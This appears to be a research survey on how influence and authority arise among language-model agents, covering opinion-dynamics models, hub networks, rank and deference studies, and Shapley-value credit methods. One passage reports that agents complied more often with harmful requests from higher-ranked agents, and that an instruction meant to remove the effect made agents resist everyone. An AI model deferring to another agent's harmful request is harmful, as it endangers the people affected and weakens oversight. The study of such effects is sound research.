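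Agents that collaborate on a mathematical proof tend to settle too early on one line of reasoning, which Lattimer and colleagues call an idea basin. Their system explores alternatives and has a team check each promising answer. On 23 difficult problems, independent agents solved 8 (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%) and the new system solved 18 (78%). If the first agent to propose a plausible idea determines what everyone works on, it controls the choice of task without any formal role. Testing this would require recording which agent proposed each idea and seeing what the group did when a different idea came first.

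### When the senior agent follows its subordinate

None of these comparisons tests whether changing a leader's decision changes the outcome. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by changing what senior agents read. In one test, an area-chair agent read a paper submitted to a machine-learning conference, four reviews and the authors' reply, then recommended acceptance or rejection. A program-chair agent received the same material and the recommendation, and made the final decision.

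The researchers kept each paper the same and replaced its reviews. In both versions, detailed reviews supported the conference's real decision and vague reviews opposed it. The first version had three detailed reviews and one vague one, while the second had one detailed review and three vague ones. Across eight models, the final decision matched the vague majority in 457 of 944 cases, or 48%. Vote-counting explains only part of this result, because the models reached the same decision from the paper alone about 31% of the time.

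The program chair had the final say, but its decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Instructions to decide independently, and to override a recommendation that only counted votes, reduced agreement with the vague majority from 48% to 28%. With these instructions, the program chair still matched the recommendation in 891 of 939 cases.

Senior agents did better when they could check a specific fact. In another test, a judge agent ruled on a court case in which one lawyer misstated a fact about the proceedings that the official record gave correctly. Only 2.9% of rulings repeated the error. This supports Agachan and colleagues' view that a manager's authority is most useful when the manager can verify the work. In a third test, agents wrote parliamentary reports from witnesses' evidence. Depending on the model, 20% to 65% of the claims they cited appeared without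 either of the two limitations the witness had attached, such as a small sample, which made the evidence look stronger than it was.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the tendency to follow the majority starts with the area chair and passes through the program chair. The near-perfect agreement between the two is consistent with this. If so, the program chair would resemble the orchestrator that approves changes it doesn't understand. But both agents read the same paper and reviews, so the program chair might have made the same decision without any recommendation. One could test this by reversing only the area chair's recommendation, keeping the paper and reviews the same, and counting how often the final decision changes.

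## Whether the central agent decides in fixed networks of language models

Experimenters can test the influence of a central position more directly by fixing who can talk to whom, giving each agent a starting opinion and recording the final opinions. They usually compare the result with the prediction of a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974.

### Repeated averaging

In the DeGroot model, an agent's opinion is a number. In each round, every agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it hears, including its own:

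*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ(*t*)

Here *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight that agent *i* gives to agent *j*, and each agent's weights add up to 1. If every agent can reach every other through some chain of links, and at least one keeps some weight on its own opinion, all the opinions converge to the same number. That number is a weighted average of the starting opinions. An agent's weight in it, πⱼ, is its final influence. These influences add up to 1 and satisfy

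πⱼ = Σᵢ πᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ

which makes them the left eigenvector of the table of weights, a form of eigenvector centrality for weighted, one-way links.

Suppose hub A gives a weight of 0.8 to its own opinion and 0.1 to each of B and C, while B and C each give 0.5 to their own opinion and 0.5 to A's. B's influence equals 0.1 times A's plus 0.5 times its own, so it is a fifth of A's. The same is true of C. A's influence is then 1/1.4, or 0.71, and the others have 0.14 each. If A starts at 1 and the others at 0, A moves to 0.8, 0.74 and 0.72 over the first three updates while the others move to 0.5, 0.65 and 0.70, and all three eventually settle at 0.71.

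Suppose each outer agent in a star network gives weight *v* to itself and the rest to the hub, while the hub gives weight *u* to itself. The hub's influence is then (1 − *v*)/(2 − *u* − *v*), regardless of the number of outer agents.

| Hub's weight on itself | Each outer agent's weight on itself | Hub's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.20 |

All three rows have the same links, so the hub has the same degree and betweenness in each. But with three agents, the hub in the last row has half as much influence as either of the others.

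The model also predicts that disagreement halves about every ln 2/(−ln |λ₂|) rounds, where λ₂ is the eigenvalue of the table of weights with the second-largest absolute value. In the example with A, B and C, |λ₂| is 0.5, so disagreement halves about every round.

### Twenty agents discussing bitcoin

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues tested these predictions in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026). Twenty agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash exchanged messages for 80 rounds on one of eight topics, such as bitcoin, veganism or remote work. Each agent started for, against or neutral. The researchers prompted "self-confident" agents to give their own previous opinion 80% of the weight and "open-minded" agents to give it 60%. Both types were to divide the rest equally among the agents they could hear. A separate language model scored the stance of every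 message.

The agents usually converged. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of their final opinions averaged 0.083, or 0.165 when the prompts left out the numerical weights. But they did not converge where DeGroot's formula predicts. The formula was right about whether a group would end up for, neutral or against 32% of the time, about as often as guessing would be. The topic mattered more than the starting opinions. Groups that began mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while groups that began mostly against it tended to stay against it. On veganism, groups drifted in favour. The speed of convergence, however, closely followed the formula for the halving time.

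This is weaker evidence about hubs than it may seem, because most of the networks were random rather than built around one dominant agent. The starting opinions were random too, and a weighted average of 20 random opinions is usually near the middle of the scale. If the group then drifts towards one side, the prediction fails however much influence the best-connected agents have.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) compared star, ring, complete and small-world networks (the last having mostly local links with a few shortcuts). In each group, 12 agents running the same small open model estimated the probability that a claim was true and revised their estimates over eight rounds. Changing the network shifted the final probability for false claims by at most 0.11, while switching between the eight models shifted it by up to 0.82. The title goes further than this result, because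 comparing whole groups can't show whether a star would have reached a different final estimate if only its hub had started with a different opinion.

Part of the reason the formula fails is that language models do more than average. When Dhayalkar showed a model one peer's opinion that differed from its own by at least 30 percentage points, between 5% and 24% of the updates, depending on the model, moved away from the peer. No set of positive weights can produce that. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, had three agents diagnose a disease together, and the probability they gave the right answer sometimes rose above every agent's starting value. They added a term that pulls each agent towards a fixed opinion of its own, *b*ᵢ, whatever the others say:

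*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *x*ᵢ(*t*) + α Σⱼ(*x*ⱼ(*t*) − *x*ᵢ(*t*)) + βᵢ(*b*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ(*t*))

The sum runs over the agents that *i* can hear. For Llama 3.1 70B, adding the extra term raised the share of variation in opinion changes explained in new runs from about 5% to 44%. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it made the predictions worse.

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about network models. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, they report that the Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which agents average their neighbors' opinions but stay permanently attached to an initial belief, closely matches the behavior of language models in stars and in fully connected networks. So a network model may still work if it includes what the agents would have concluded on their own. In such a model, a hub has less influence when the other agents are more strongly attached to their initial beliefs.

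### What agreement with the hub measures

*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied star networks with one hub and six outer agents. The agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had reviewed in the first half of 2025. The researchers chose GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, which are all old by now, so that the claims would be newer than the models' training data.

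Each outer agent gave a verdict and a confidence score. The hub read these reports and gave its own verdict and confidence score. The group's decision was a vote in which each verdict was weighted by its confidence and by α, the hub's self-weight, for the hub or 1 − α for each outer agent. The table shows, for five values of α, the accuracy of the group's decision, the average accuracy of the outer agents, and the share of outer agents that agreed with the decision.

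| Model | Measure | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Decision's accuracy | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | Outer agents' accuracy | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | Agreement with decision | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o | Decision's accuracy | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | Outer agents' accuracy | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
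| GPT-4o | Agreement with decision | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Decision's accuracy | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Outer agents' accuracy | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Agreement with decision | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.73 |

A self-weight of 0.75 was best for all three models, but the other agents can still outvote the hub at that weight. If all agents are equally confident, the hub's vote counts 0.75 and the other six count 0.25 each, or 1.5 together. The hub can overrule the others if they split four to two against it, but not if they split five to one.

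The agreement figures can't measure how far the outer agents follow the hub, because those agents gave their verdicts without seeing anyone else's, so influence could run only towards the hub. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the formula. At a self-weight of 0, the decision is the outer agents' majority, adjusted for confidence, so agreement should usually be highest there, yet it was lowest. The outer agents' own accuracy also rose from 0.62 to 0.80 with Llama, although the hub's self-weight should not have affected it. Han and colleagues suggest that a more self-reliant hub makes steadier decisions, but that explains neither the low agreement at 0 nor the rise in the outer agents' accuracy.

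In another experiment, they put a GPT-3.5 hub above one branch of GPT-3.5 agents and one of GPT-4o agents. The decision agreed with 81% of the GPT-3.5 agents but only 69% of the GPT-4o agents, although the GPT-4o agents were more accurate (0.77 against 0.73). Han and colleagues conclude that the hub is more receptive to reasoning that resembles its own. That may be true, but copies of a model often give the same answer without communicating, even when it is wrong. The correlated votes that distort voting power indices can therefore also look like leadership. To separate the two explanations, one could give a fresh copy of the hub's model the same claims without the reports and see how often its verdict differs from the hub's.

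### Randomising the starting opinions

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, proposes a test for groups that discuss over several rounds. The experimenter assigns the starting opinions, runs the discussion many times from different starting averages, and checks whether the final average depends on them. If *m*₀ is the starting average, *p* is the opinion the model gives when asked alone, and κ is the strength of the pull towards it, the final average is

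*m* = (1 − κ)*m*₀ + κ*p*

Plotting final averages against starting averages gives a line with a slope of 1 − κ. A slope near 1 means the agents combined their starting opinions, while a slope near 0 means they ended up at the model's own opinion wherever they started. Suppose the model's own opinion, *p*, is 20 on a scale of 0 to 100, and groups that start at 30 and 70 end at 25 and 45. The difference between the groups has shrunk from 40 to 20, so the slope is 0.5, and the starting opinions and the model's own opinion have equal weight in the final average.

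On debatable questions, such as whether remote work is good, groups running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Gemini 3.5 Flash all had slopes near 1, and their averages moved by at most 1.5 points. On the claim that the Earth is flat, GPT-5.5 and Claude groups ended 46 points below their starting average, close to the models' own view. The averages of Gemini groups barely moved, so these groups kept averaging even when the answer was obvious.

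A group's average can't go below 0, which could distort results for claims that the models firmly reject. Yang therefore also used questions with answers in the middle of the scale, such as the percentage of the Earth's surface covered by water. Qwen 3.7 Max groups ended near 71 whether they started at 15 or 90. For DeepSeek and Gemini groups, the slope was 1.01, so they kept their starting average.

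These results seem to contradict the drift on bitcoin and veganism that Yazici and colleagues found. But the studies used different models, and Yazici's agents wrote messages while Yang's agents in this test stated numbers. When Yang had groups of six agents argue in ordinary text, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups converged, but DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen groups stayed far apart. Groups don't always converge on simpler tasks either. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), agents on fixed networks quickly reduced the number of competing conventions, but only a minority of groups reached a single one in the early rounds.

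The same experiments show that an agent's response to a single neighbour doesn't reveal how it will respond to a group, which is a problem for filling in DeGroot's table of weights by testing agents in pairs. When shown one neighbour's number, DeepSeek moved 43% of the way towards it and Claude only 15%. Yet in the text discussions, the Claude groups converged and the DeepSeek groups didn't.

Yang's test shows whether the starting opinions mattered, but not whose. It can also make a hub's influence look like a built-in bias. If the hub in the first example starts at 80 and the other two agents at 20, the group's average is 40, but the three converge to about 63. The average rises by 23 points because the hub's opinion counts for more, not because the agents are drawn towards a prior opinion. For a star, the experimenter should randomise the hub's starting opinion separately from the others'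 and estimate a slope for each agent. DeGroot's model predicts 0.71 for the hub and 0.14 for each of the others. If the hub's slope is near 0, its starting opinion had little or no effect, even if the group often agreed with it.

### Biases that appear only in groups

Asking a model for its opinion in isolation may not be enough to predict what a group of its copies will drift toward. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words, gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. All the agents run the same model and any two can meet, so there is no hub.

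Groups of 24 agents sometimes amplified the preference that single agents had before the game. In other cases, they reversed that preference or developed a preference that single agents did not have. When the options were "her" and "his", groups running Qwen or Phi settled on "her" and groups running GPT-4o or Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences.

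Larger groups were more predictable. To simulate them with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word given every possible memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. For one pair of words, GPT-4o groups settled on the same word in 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and practically all runs with 1,000. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

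With 1,000 agents, such a group would have chosen the same word whoever spoke first, but an investigator could easily credit the result to whichever agent first used that word. A fair baseline for a star network is therefore a group of the same size, running the same model, in which no agent is central. Flint and colleagues' results come from a game with two words, so they don't show how large this effect would be in real work.

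### Stronger models in equal positions

Agents can also differ in influence when their positions are equal. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) put 12 copies of a larger model and 12 copies of a smaller one from the same family into one group. Each model had its own meaningless five-letter label, and every agent's memory started full of its model's label. Agents then met in random pairs, and the listener remembered the label that the speaker said. Since the labels were equally good, neither knowledge nor a shared opinion could determine the outcome.

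The larger model's label won 81% of the runs with Claude 5 models, 83% with Qwen 3.5, and 67% with GPT-5 and with Gemma 4, compared with 50% expected by chance. When three models of similar size from different families competed, they won 39%, 36% and 25% of the runs, not far from a third each. Minegishi and colleagues attribute the larger models' advantage to their more consistent repetition of the most common label in their memory, which makes them yield less to other agents. In DeGroot's terms, they put more weight on their own opinion, which raises an agent's influence at any position in the network.

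Developers often use their strongest model as the orchestrator, so if its opinion prevails, the reason could be the model itself, its central position or both. To find out, one could also run the team with a weaker model at the centre and the stronger one in an outer position. If the stronger model's opinion still prevails, its central position was not the main cause.

### Superiors and subordinates

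An agent's title is another possible source of influence. Han and colleagues told the hub in its prompt that it was the central agent, so even their experiment did not separate position from rank. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) studied rank alone. It gave pairs of agents roles such as school principal and teacher, or justice and lawyer, and had one try to persuade the other. *Science News* covered the research in August 2026 in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* (Burton, 2026).

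All six models were easier to persuade when the persuader had the higher rank, but the differences were small. With GPT-5, superiors succeeded in 18.2% of conversations and subordinates in 15.7%. The largest gap was 6.4 percentage points. Agents also complied more often with harmful requests from superiors. With GPT-4.1, for example, the rates were 9.8% and 6.1%. Both gaps tended to be smaller in larger models. When the researchers told GPT-5 not to show the effect, superiors succeeded in only 1.8% of conversations and subordinates in 1.6%. The instruction almost removed the gap, but it seems to have done so by making the agents resist everyone.

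*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) found a much larger effect by stating the hierarchy explicitly. Two agents rated the sentiment of a film review, saw each other's rating and could revise their own. Barkett counted a revision towards the partner's rating as deference. When both agents ran GPT-4.1 nano and had equal status, they deferred in 42.5% and 44.1% of trials. When one was the "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the senior deferred in 24% and the junior in 59%. An earlier version that described the agents' credentials without saying whose judgement took precedence produced a gap of only 6 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

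Rank worked differently when the agents ran different models.

| Status of the two agents | GPT-4.1 nano defers | GPT-3.5 Turbo defers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano senior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Barkett concludes that differences in capability outweigh rank, because making the weaker model senior had almost no effect. But with equal status, the stronger model deferred nearly as often as the weaker one, so capability alone did not produce a leader. Mixed pairs may have had higher rates of deference simply because they disagreed more often. An agent can defer only if the two ratings differ, and two copies of one model probably give the same rating more often than two different models do. Counting only the trials in which the agents disagreed would remove this problem.

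When the stronger model got the senior title, it deferred half as much, while its partner deferred as much as before. In DeGroot's terms, the title increased the weight the senior agent gave its own opinion, but not the weight the junior agent gave the senior's opinion. An agent can therefore gain influence from a title even if other agents don't treat it differently.

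## Measuring what each agent changes in panels of language models

Titles, votes and network positions are indirect evidence of influence. A more direct test is to run a panel without one of its agents and see what changes. Most researchers who do this measure the change in accuracy, which shows how much the agent contributes to good results. This doesn't necessarily show who decides, because an agent can have a lot of influence over the panel's decisions without improving them.

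### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Let *v*(*S*) be the score of a group of agents *S*, such as the percentage of questions it answers correctly, and let *N* be the full team of *n* agents. The leave-one-out value of agent *i* is the drop in the score when *i* leaves:

LOOᵢ = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, used this comparison to train pairs of agents on maths problems. One agent reasoned and the other wrote the solution. A shared reward would have let either agent benefit from the other's work, so they rewarded each agent for its own effect. This often improved the results, though the gains varied between models and datasets.

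The Shapley value is the average amount an agent adds when the team assembles one agent at a time in random order:

φᵢ = Σ |*S*|!(*n* − |*S*| − 1)!/*n*! × (*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*))

The sum runs over every group *S* that does not include *i*, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those agents come before *i*. (The Shapley-Shubik index is the same formula applied to votes.)

Suppose agent A scores 60% alone, agent B scores 50% alone, and together they score 70%. An empty team scores 0. If A joins first, A adds 60 points and B adds 10. If B joins first, B adds 50 and A adds 20. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 40 points for A and 30 for B, while the leave-one-out values are only 20 and 10.

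The Shapley values add up to the team's 70 points. The leave-one-out values add up to 30, because neither agent gets credit for questions that both can answer. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) lists four properties that only the Shapley value combines: the values add up to the team's total, interchangeable agents get equal values, an agent that never adds anything gets zero, and values can be added across tasks.

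The contributions of identical agents overlap completely. If two copies of A score 60% alone and 60% together, each has a leave-one-out value of 0, although the team needs one of them. Their Shapley values are 30 percentage points each. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives a similar example in which three agents write the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Each agent has a leave-one-out value of 0 and a Shapley value of a third of the points.

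Splitting credit between copies also distorts measures of concentration. Adding a second copy of A halves the first copy's value and raises the effective number of contributors from 1 to 2, even though the second copy adds no new judgement. As with votes, an investigator should count agents that always agree as a single agent.

### An auction with a jury

Shapley values can also reveal contributions that don't appear in a list of who did which task. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, describe a system called SALE, in which four agents compete for every task. The agents run Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the largest costs about seven times as much per token as the smallest. An auction works as follows:

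1. Each agent submits a short plan for the task as its bid.
2. All four agents act as a jury and score every plan from 0 to 5, including their own.
3. A formula estimates a plan's cost from its length and the agent's price. It estimates the plan's value from the jury's scores and from how unpredictable the wording is. The plan with the lowest cost minus value wins provisionally.
4. Agents cheaper than the provisional winner read winning and losing plans from similar past auctions, then submit revised plans. If one of these beats the provisional winner, it wins instead.
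5. The winner carries out the task alone.

The researchers tested SALE on 753 web-search and coding tasks that take people between a few seconds and an hour. It completed 67.3% of the search tasks and 61.1% of the coding tasks, compared with 63.8% and 58.4% for the largest agent working alone. With SALE, the largest agent did 35% of the search tasks and 60% of the coding tasks.

To calculate Shapley values, the researchers restricted the auction to different groups of agents. Leaving an agent out removed its bids, jury scores and past plans. The table gives each agent's percentage share of the total contribution, with and without the shared memory in step 4.

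| Tasks | Shared memory | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, easiest | No | 22.0 | 23.9 | 24.1 | 30.0 |
| Search, easiest | Yes | 25.6 | 24.2 | 26.3 | 23.9 |
| Search, hardest | No | 0.0 | 13.9 | 38.9 | 47.2 |
| Search, hardest | Yes | 7.1 | 24.2 | 35.6 | 33.1 |
| Coding, easiest | No | 23.2 | 23.8 | 24.3 | 28.7 |
| Coding, easiest | Yes | 26.2 | 24.5 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Coding, hardest | No | 0.0 | 9.6 | 24.6 | 65.8 |
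| Coding, hardest | Yes | 9.3 | 26.5 | 33.8 | 30.4 |

Without memory, the largest agent had the highest value at all five difficulty levels in both kinds of task, even though the auction did not always choose it most often. Alazraki and colleagues conclude that the system benefits from the largest agent's work on the jury. Memory lowered that agent's share at every level. With memory, the smaller agents could learn from past winning plans, so the team probably depended less on the largest one. The smallest agent's cumulative share of search tasks rose from 3.7% early in the run to 11.1% by the end.

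The jury explanation is plausible, since a smaller jury made the system perform worse in a separate test. But the Shapley values can't confirm it, because calculating them involves removing an agent from all its roles at once. The comparison also appears to mix two versions of the system, using Shapley values from the auction without memory and selection rates from the auction with memory.

An agent can even have the highest Shapley value without doing any tasks or serving on a jury. Suppose a large agent scores 60% alone and a small one scores 50%, but an auction gives every task to the small agent because it is cheaper, so the pair scores 50%. The large agent adds 60 points if it joins first, because it then works alone, and 0 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 30. The small agent adds 50 points if it joins first and lowers the score by 10 if it joins second, so its Shapley value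 is 20.

One could measure a juror's influence on assignments by changing its scores and recalculating the winner. Suppose the leading plan's cost minus value is −3.0, the runner-up's is −2.8, and a juror whose scores have a weight of 0.1 gave the runner-up a 2. If it had given a 5, the runner-up would have reached −3.1 and won. This calculation needs only the recorded scores. However, a new provisional winner could change which agents may revise their plans, and checking that would require rerunning the auction.

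### Contribution and authority

SALE's Shapley values measure contribution to correct answers, which is different from authority. An agent that always imposes a wrong answer has great authority and a negative contribution. Measuring authority requires counting how often an agent changes the group's decision, whether or not the change improves it.

Suppose three teams each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, with and without a particular agent:

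| What the agent does | Wrong answers it corrects | Right answers it overturns | Effect on score | Decisions it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects mistakes | 30 | 0 | +30 | 30 |
| Helps and harms equally | 20 | 20 | 0 | 40 |
| Overrules a better group | 12 | 42 | −30 | 54 |

The agent that overrules a better group has the most authority but the lowest contribution. If a question has more than two possible answers, the count should also include changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect the score. Counting changes works even for decisions with no right answer, such as which feature of a program to build first.

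The Shapley value can also measure authority if success means reaching the same decision as the full team, right or wrong. Let *v*(*S*) be 1 if group *S* reaches that decision and 0 if it doesn't. The values then divide responsibility for the decision among the agents. If every group that includes agent D reaches it and no other group does, D gets 1 and the others get 0. If every agent would have reached it alone, they all get equal shares, which shows only that they agree.

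Removing an agent tests its exercised power, and reversing its answer tests its potential power, in the terms Kling and colleagues used for the Pirate Party. Removing an agent that agrees with everyone else changes nothing, but the group might have followed it if it had given the opposite answer.

### The cost of running every team

A team of *n* agents has 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups, so four agents form 15 groups and ten agents form 1,023. One can calculate what each group would decide in a weighted vote, but with language models one has to run each group on every task, often several times.

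Computing exact Shapley values doesn't always require running every group of agents. *HiveMind* (2025) describes a method for teams with a fixed flow of work that skips groups that couldn't produce a result and reuses calculations that groups share. If too many groups remain, one can estimate the values by adding agents in random orders and averaging what each agent adds.

The error of such an estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. *SwarmHarness* (2026) puts the standard error below 1% with 100 samples, but the error also depends on how much an agent's added value varies. In the example with A and B, A adds either 60 or 20 points, so the standard deviation is 20 points and the standard error with 100 random orders is 20/√100 = 2 points.

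Sampling can also break the properties that make the Shapley value attractive. *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) acknowledges that its sampled values may not add up exactly to the team's score and that equivalent agents may get slightly different values. Sampling complete orderings of the agents and crediting every agent in each one at least keeps the total correct.

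Randomness in the models adds further error. Suppose a full team answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and the team without agent B answers 60 of 100 different questions correctly. B's leave-one-out value is 10 points, but its standard error is about 6.7 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Using the same questions for both runs usually reduces the error, because differences in question difficulty then cancel out.

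Scoring the same answers again can produce a different result. Jiang and colleagues had a language model check medical answers against 206 criteria three times, using settings meant to remove randomness. The three verdicts on the full team's answer disagreed for 5.3% of the criteria, and those on the answer from at least one group of agents disagreed for 22.3%.

Randomness makes every agent look more powerful when influence is measured by counting changed decisions. If a team changes its answer to 15% of questions when it is rerun with the same agents, and to 25% when one agent is removed, only the extra 10 percentage points are evidence of that agent's influence. An investigator therefore needs some reruns with nothing changed.

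### Scores from ratings and agreement

A cheaper approach is to let the agents rate one another. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration*, did this in an early system called DyLAN. Agents answer a question over several rounds and rate the answers from the previous round. An agent's importance in one round depends on the ratings it gets from agents in the next, weighted by their own importance:

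*I*(*t* − 1, *i*) = Σⱼ *I*(*t*, *j*) × *w*(*t* − 1, *i*, *j*)

Here *w*(*t* − 1, *i*, *j*) is the rating that agent *j* gives to agent *i*'s previous answer. Suppose agents A and B each have an importance of 0.5 in the last round. A rates its own previous answer 0.7 and B's 0.3, while B rates A's previous answer 0.6 and its own 0.4. A's importance in the previous round is then 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65, and B's is 0.35. Over both rounds, A's importance adds up to 1.15 and B's to 0.85.

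DyLAN keeps the agents with the highest total scores. Cutting a programming team from 12 agents to 8 this way raised its success rate from 76.2% to 82.9%, so the scores were useful for choosing a team. As evidence of authority, they have the same weakness as Crozier's questionnaires, in which hardly anyone named the mechanics. An agent can also rate an answer highly and then ignore it.

Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems*, replaced ratings with a comparison of the answers themselves. Their system, SelfOrg, converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how similar it is to the average of all the answers:

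ψᵢ = cos(*r*ᵢ, *r*(average))

They present this as an approximation to a Shapley value in which a group's worth is how closely its average answer resembles the whole team's. An agent can therefore score high by agreeing with the others, without influencing any of them.

SelfOrg then uses the scores to route answers from higher-scoring agents to lower-scoring agents with similar answers. The lower-scoring agents revise their answers in response. A high-scoring agent can become "a hub of influence akin to a spontaneously elected leader", so using the scores this way may create the concentration that they seem to measure.

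The score can also hide that concentration afterwards. Suppose two of four agents give the same answer and the other two each give a different one. The matching pair scores highest, and SelfOrg passes its answer to the others. If they adopt it, all four agents have the same score in the next round, although the pair determined the result. An investigator would need to keep the scores and answers from every round to notice this.

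There is some direct evidence that the routing changes answers. When an agent received the top scorer's answer, its chance of solving the task rose from 49% to 69%. Comparing these agents with ones that received a low scorer's answer would show how much of the increase depends on the sender. The figure also omits cases where an agent switched from one wrong answer to another.

Routing by agreement works best when right answers match and wrong ones differ. With a small Qwen model, SelfOrg's average accuracy was 45.1%, compared with 41.2% for a single agent. With a team of four different models, SelfOrg reached 66.1% on a set of maths questions, better than choosing one of the models at random (53.9%) but worse than always using the best one (76.4%). SelfOrg's scoring gave influence to agents that agreed with each other, which were not always the most competent.

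Later systems include similar feedback. *Self-Adapting Group of Experts for Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) also has higher-scoring agents guide lower-scoring ones. It limits how many messages each agent receives per round, but one agent can still send messages to all the others. In SwarmHarness, agents with more credit get more work, which earns them more credit, although a penalty for heavy workloads redirects some tasks. If high scores bring opportunities to earn more, a high score is partly a result of earlier ones. Assigning some tasks at random would help separate an agent's ability from this advantage.

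### Replaying a run with one message changed

Counterfactual replay reruns a recorded episode with one agent's output changed, to see whether the outcome changes. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses it to calculate the value of individual messages. Its method, C3, returns to just before an agent wrote a message and has the same agent write several alternatives. It then runs the rest of the team several times after each alternative. A message's credit is its average result minus the average result of the other alternatives.

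Suppose an agent writes four plans, and the team continues four times from each. The plans lead to the right answer three times, twice, once and never. The best plan's credit is its success rate minus the average success rate of the other three, which is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

The researchers tested C3 on a pair of agents that solve maths problems, one writing a plan and the other a solution. With four reruns per plan, C3's rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with rankings based on 16 fresh reruns. Rankings from a model trained to predict the results without any reruns had a correlation of only 0.29.

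Rankings of alternative opening messages became much less reliable in longer chains of agents. The researchers split the reruns into two halves and compared how each half ranked the alternatives. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. Random variation roughly doubled between the shortest and longest chains, but the main cause was that the choice of opening message affected the final result much less in the longest chain. The first agent in that chain seems to have had little influence on correctness, though a later one could still have had a lot.

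Replacing an agent's message also avoids a bias that comes from removing the agent. When another agent is set up to receive a plan but gets an empty message, its response partly reflects how it handles missing information. More reruns make the estimate more precise but don't remove this bias.

C3's credit still measures contribution, because it depends on whether the final answer is correct. The paper also reports "influence", which is closer to authority. Influence measures how much information the choice of alternative message gives about the next agent's response. If two equally likely messages always lead to two different responses, the influence is 1 bit. If the responses don't depend on the message, it is 0. To measure authority, one would compare the group's decisions instead of the next agent's wording.

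Both measures can miss the power of a stubborn agent. C3 takes its alternatives from the agent itself, so if the agent always gives the same answer, every alternative may lead to the same decision. The agent's credit and influence would then be close to zero even if the group always obeys it. To detect this, an investigator has to insert an answer the agent would not have given, such as a reversed recommendation from the area chair.

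A replay is exact only if the log contains everything that affects the later agents, including tool results, stored memories and the choice of who acts next. Even then, replays are unreliable when agents have acted on the outside world, because restoring the text of a conversation doesn't undo a change to a website.

### Tracing credit through a single run

Jiang and colleagues calculate Shapley values without any reruns. A language model takes each point that a grader would award to the final output, traces it back through the conversation to find which agents' statements supported it, and writes the result as a logical rule. The method then calculates the values from these rules.

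In one of their examples, a correct diagnosis is worth 10 points. Agents A and B together provided enough support for it, and so did agent C alone, so the rule is "(A and B) or C". If the three agents join in random order, C completes the support in four of the six possible orders, and A and B complete it in one each. C therefore gets 6.67 points, and A and B get 1.67 each. The final prescription is worth 20 points and required A, B and D, so each gets 6.67. In total, A and B have 8.33 points each, and C and D have 6.67 each.

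The researchers compared several methods on 50 medical questions, each answered by three agents working independently.

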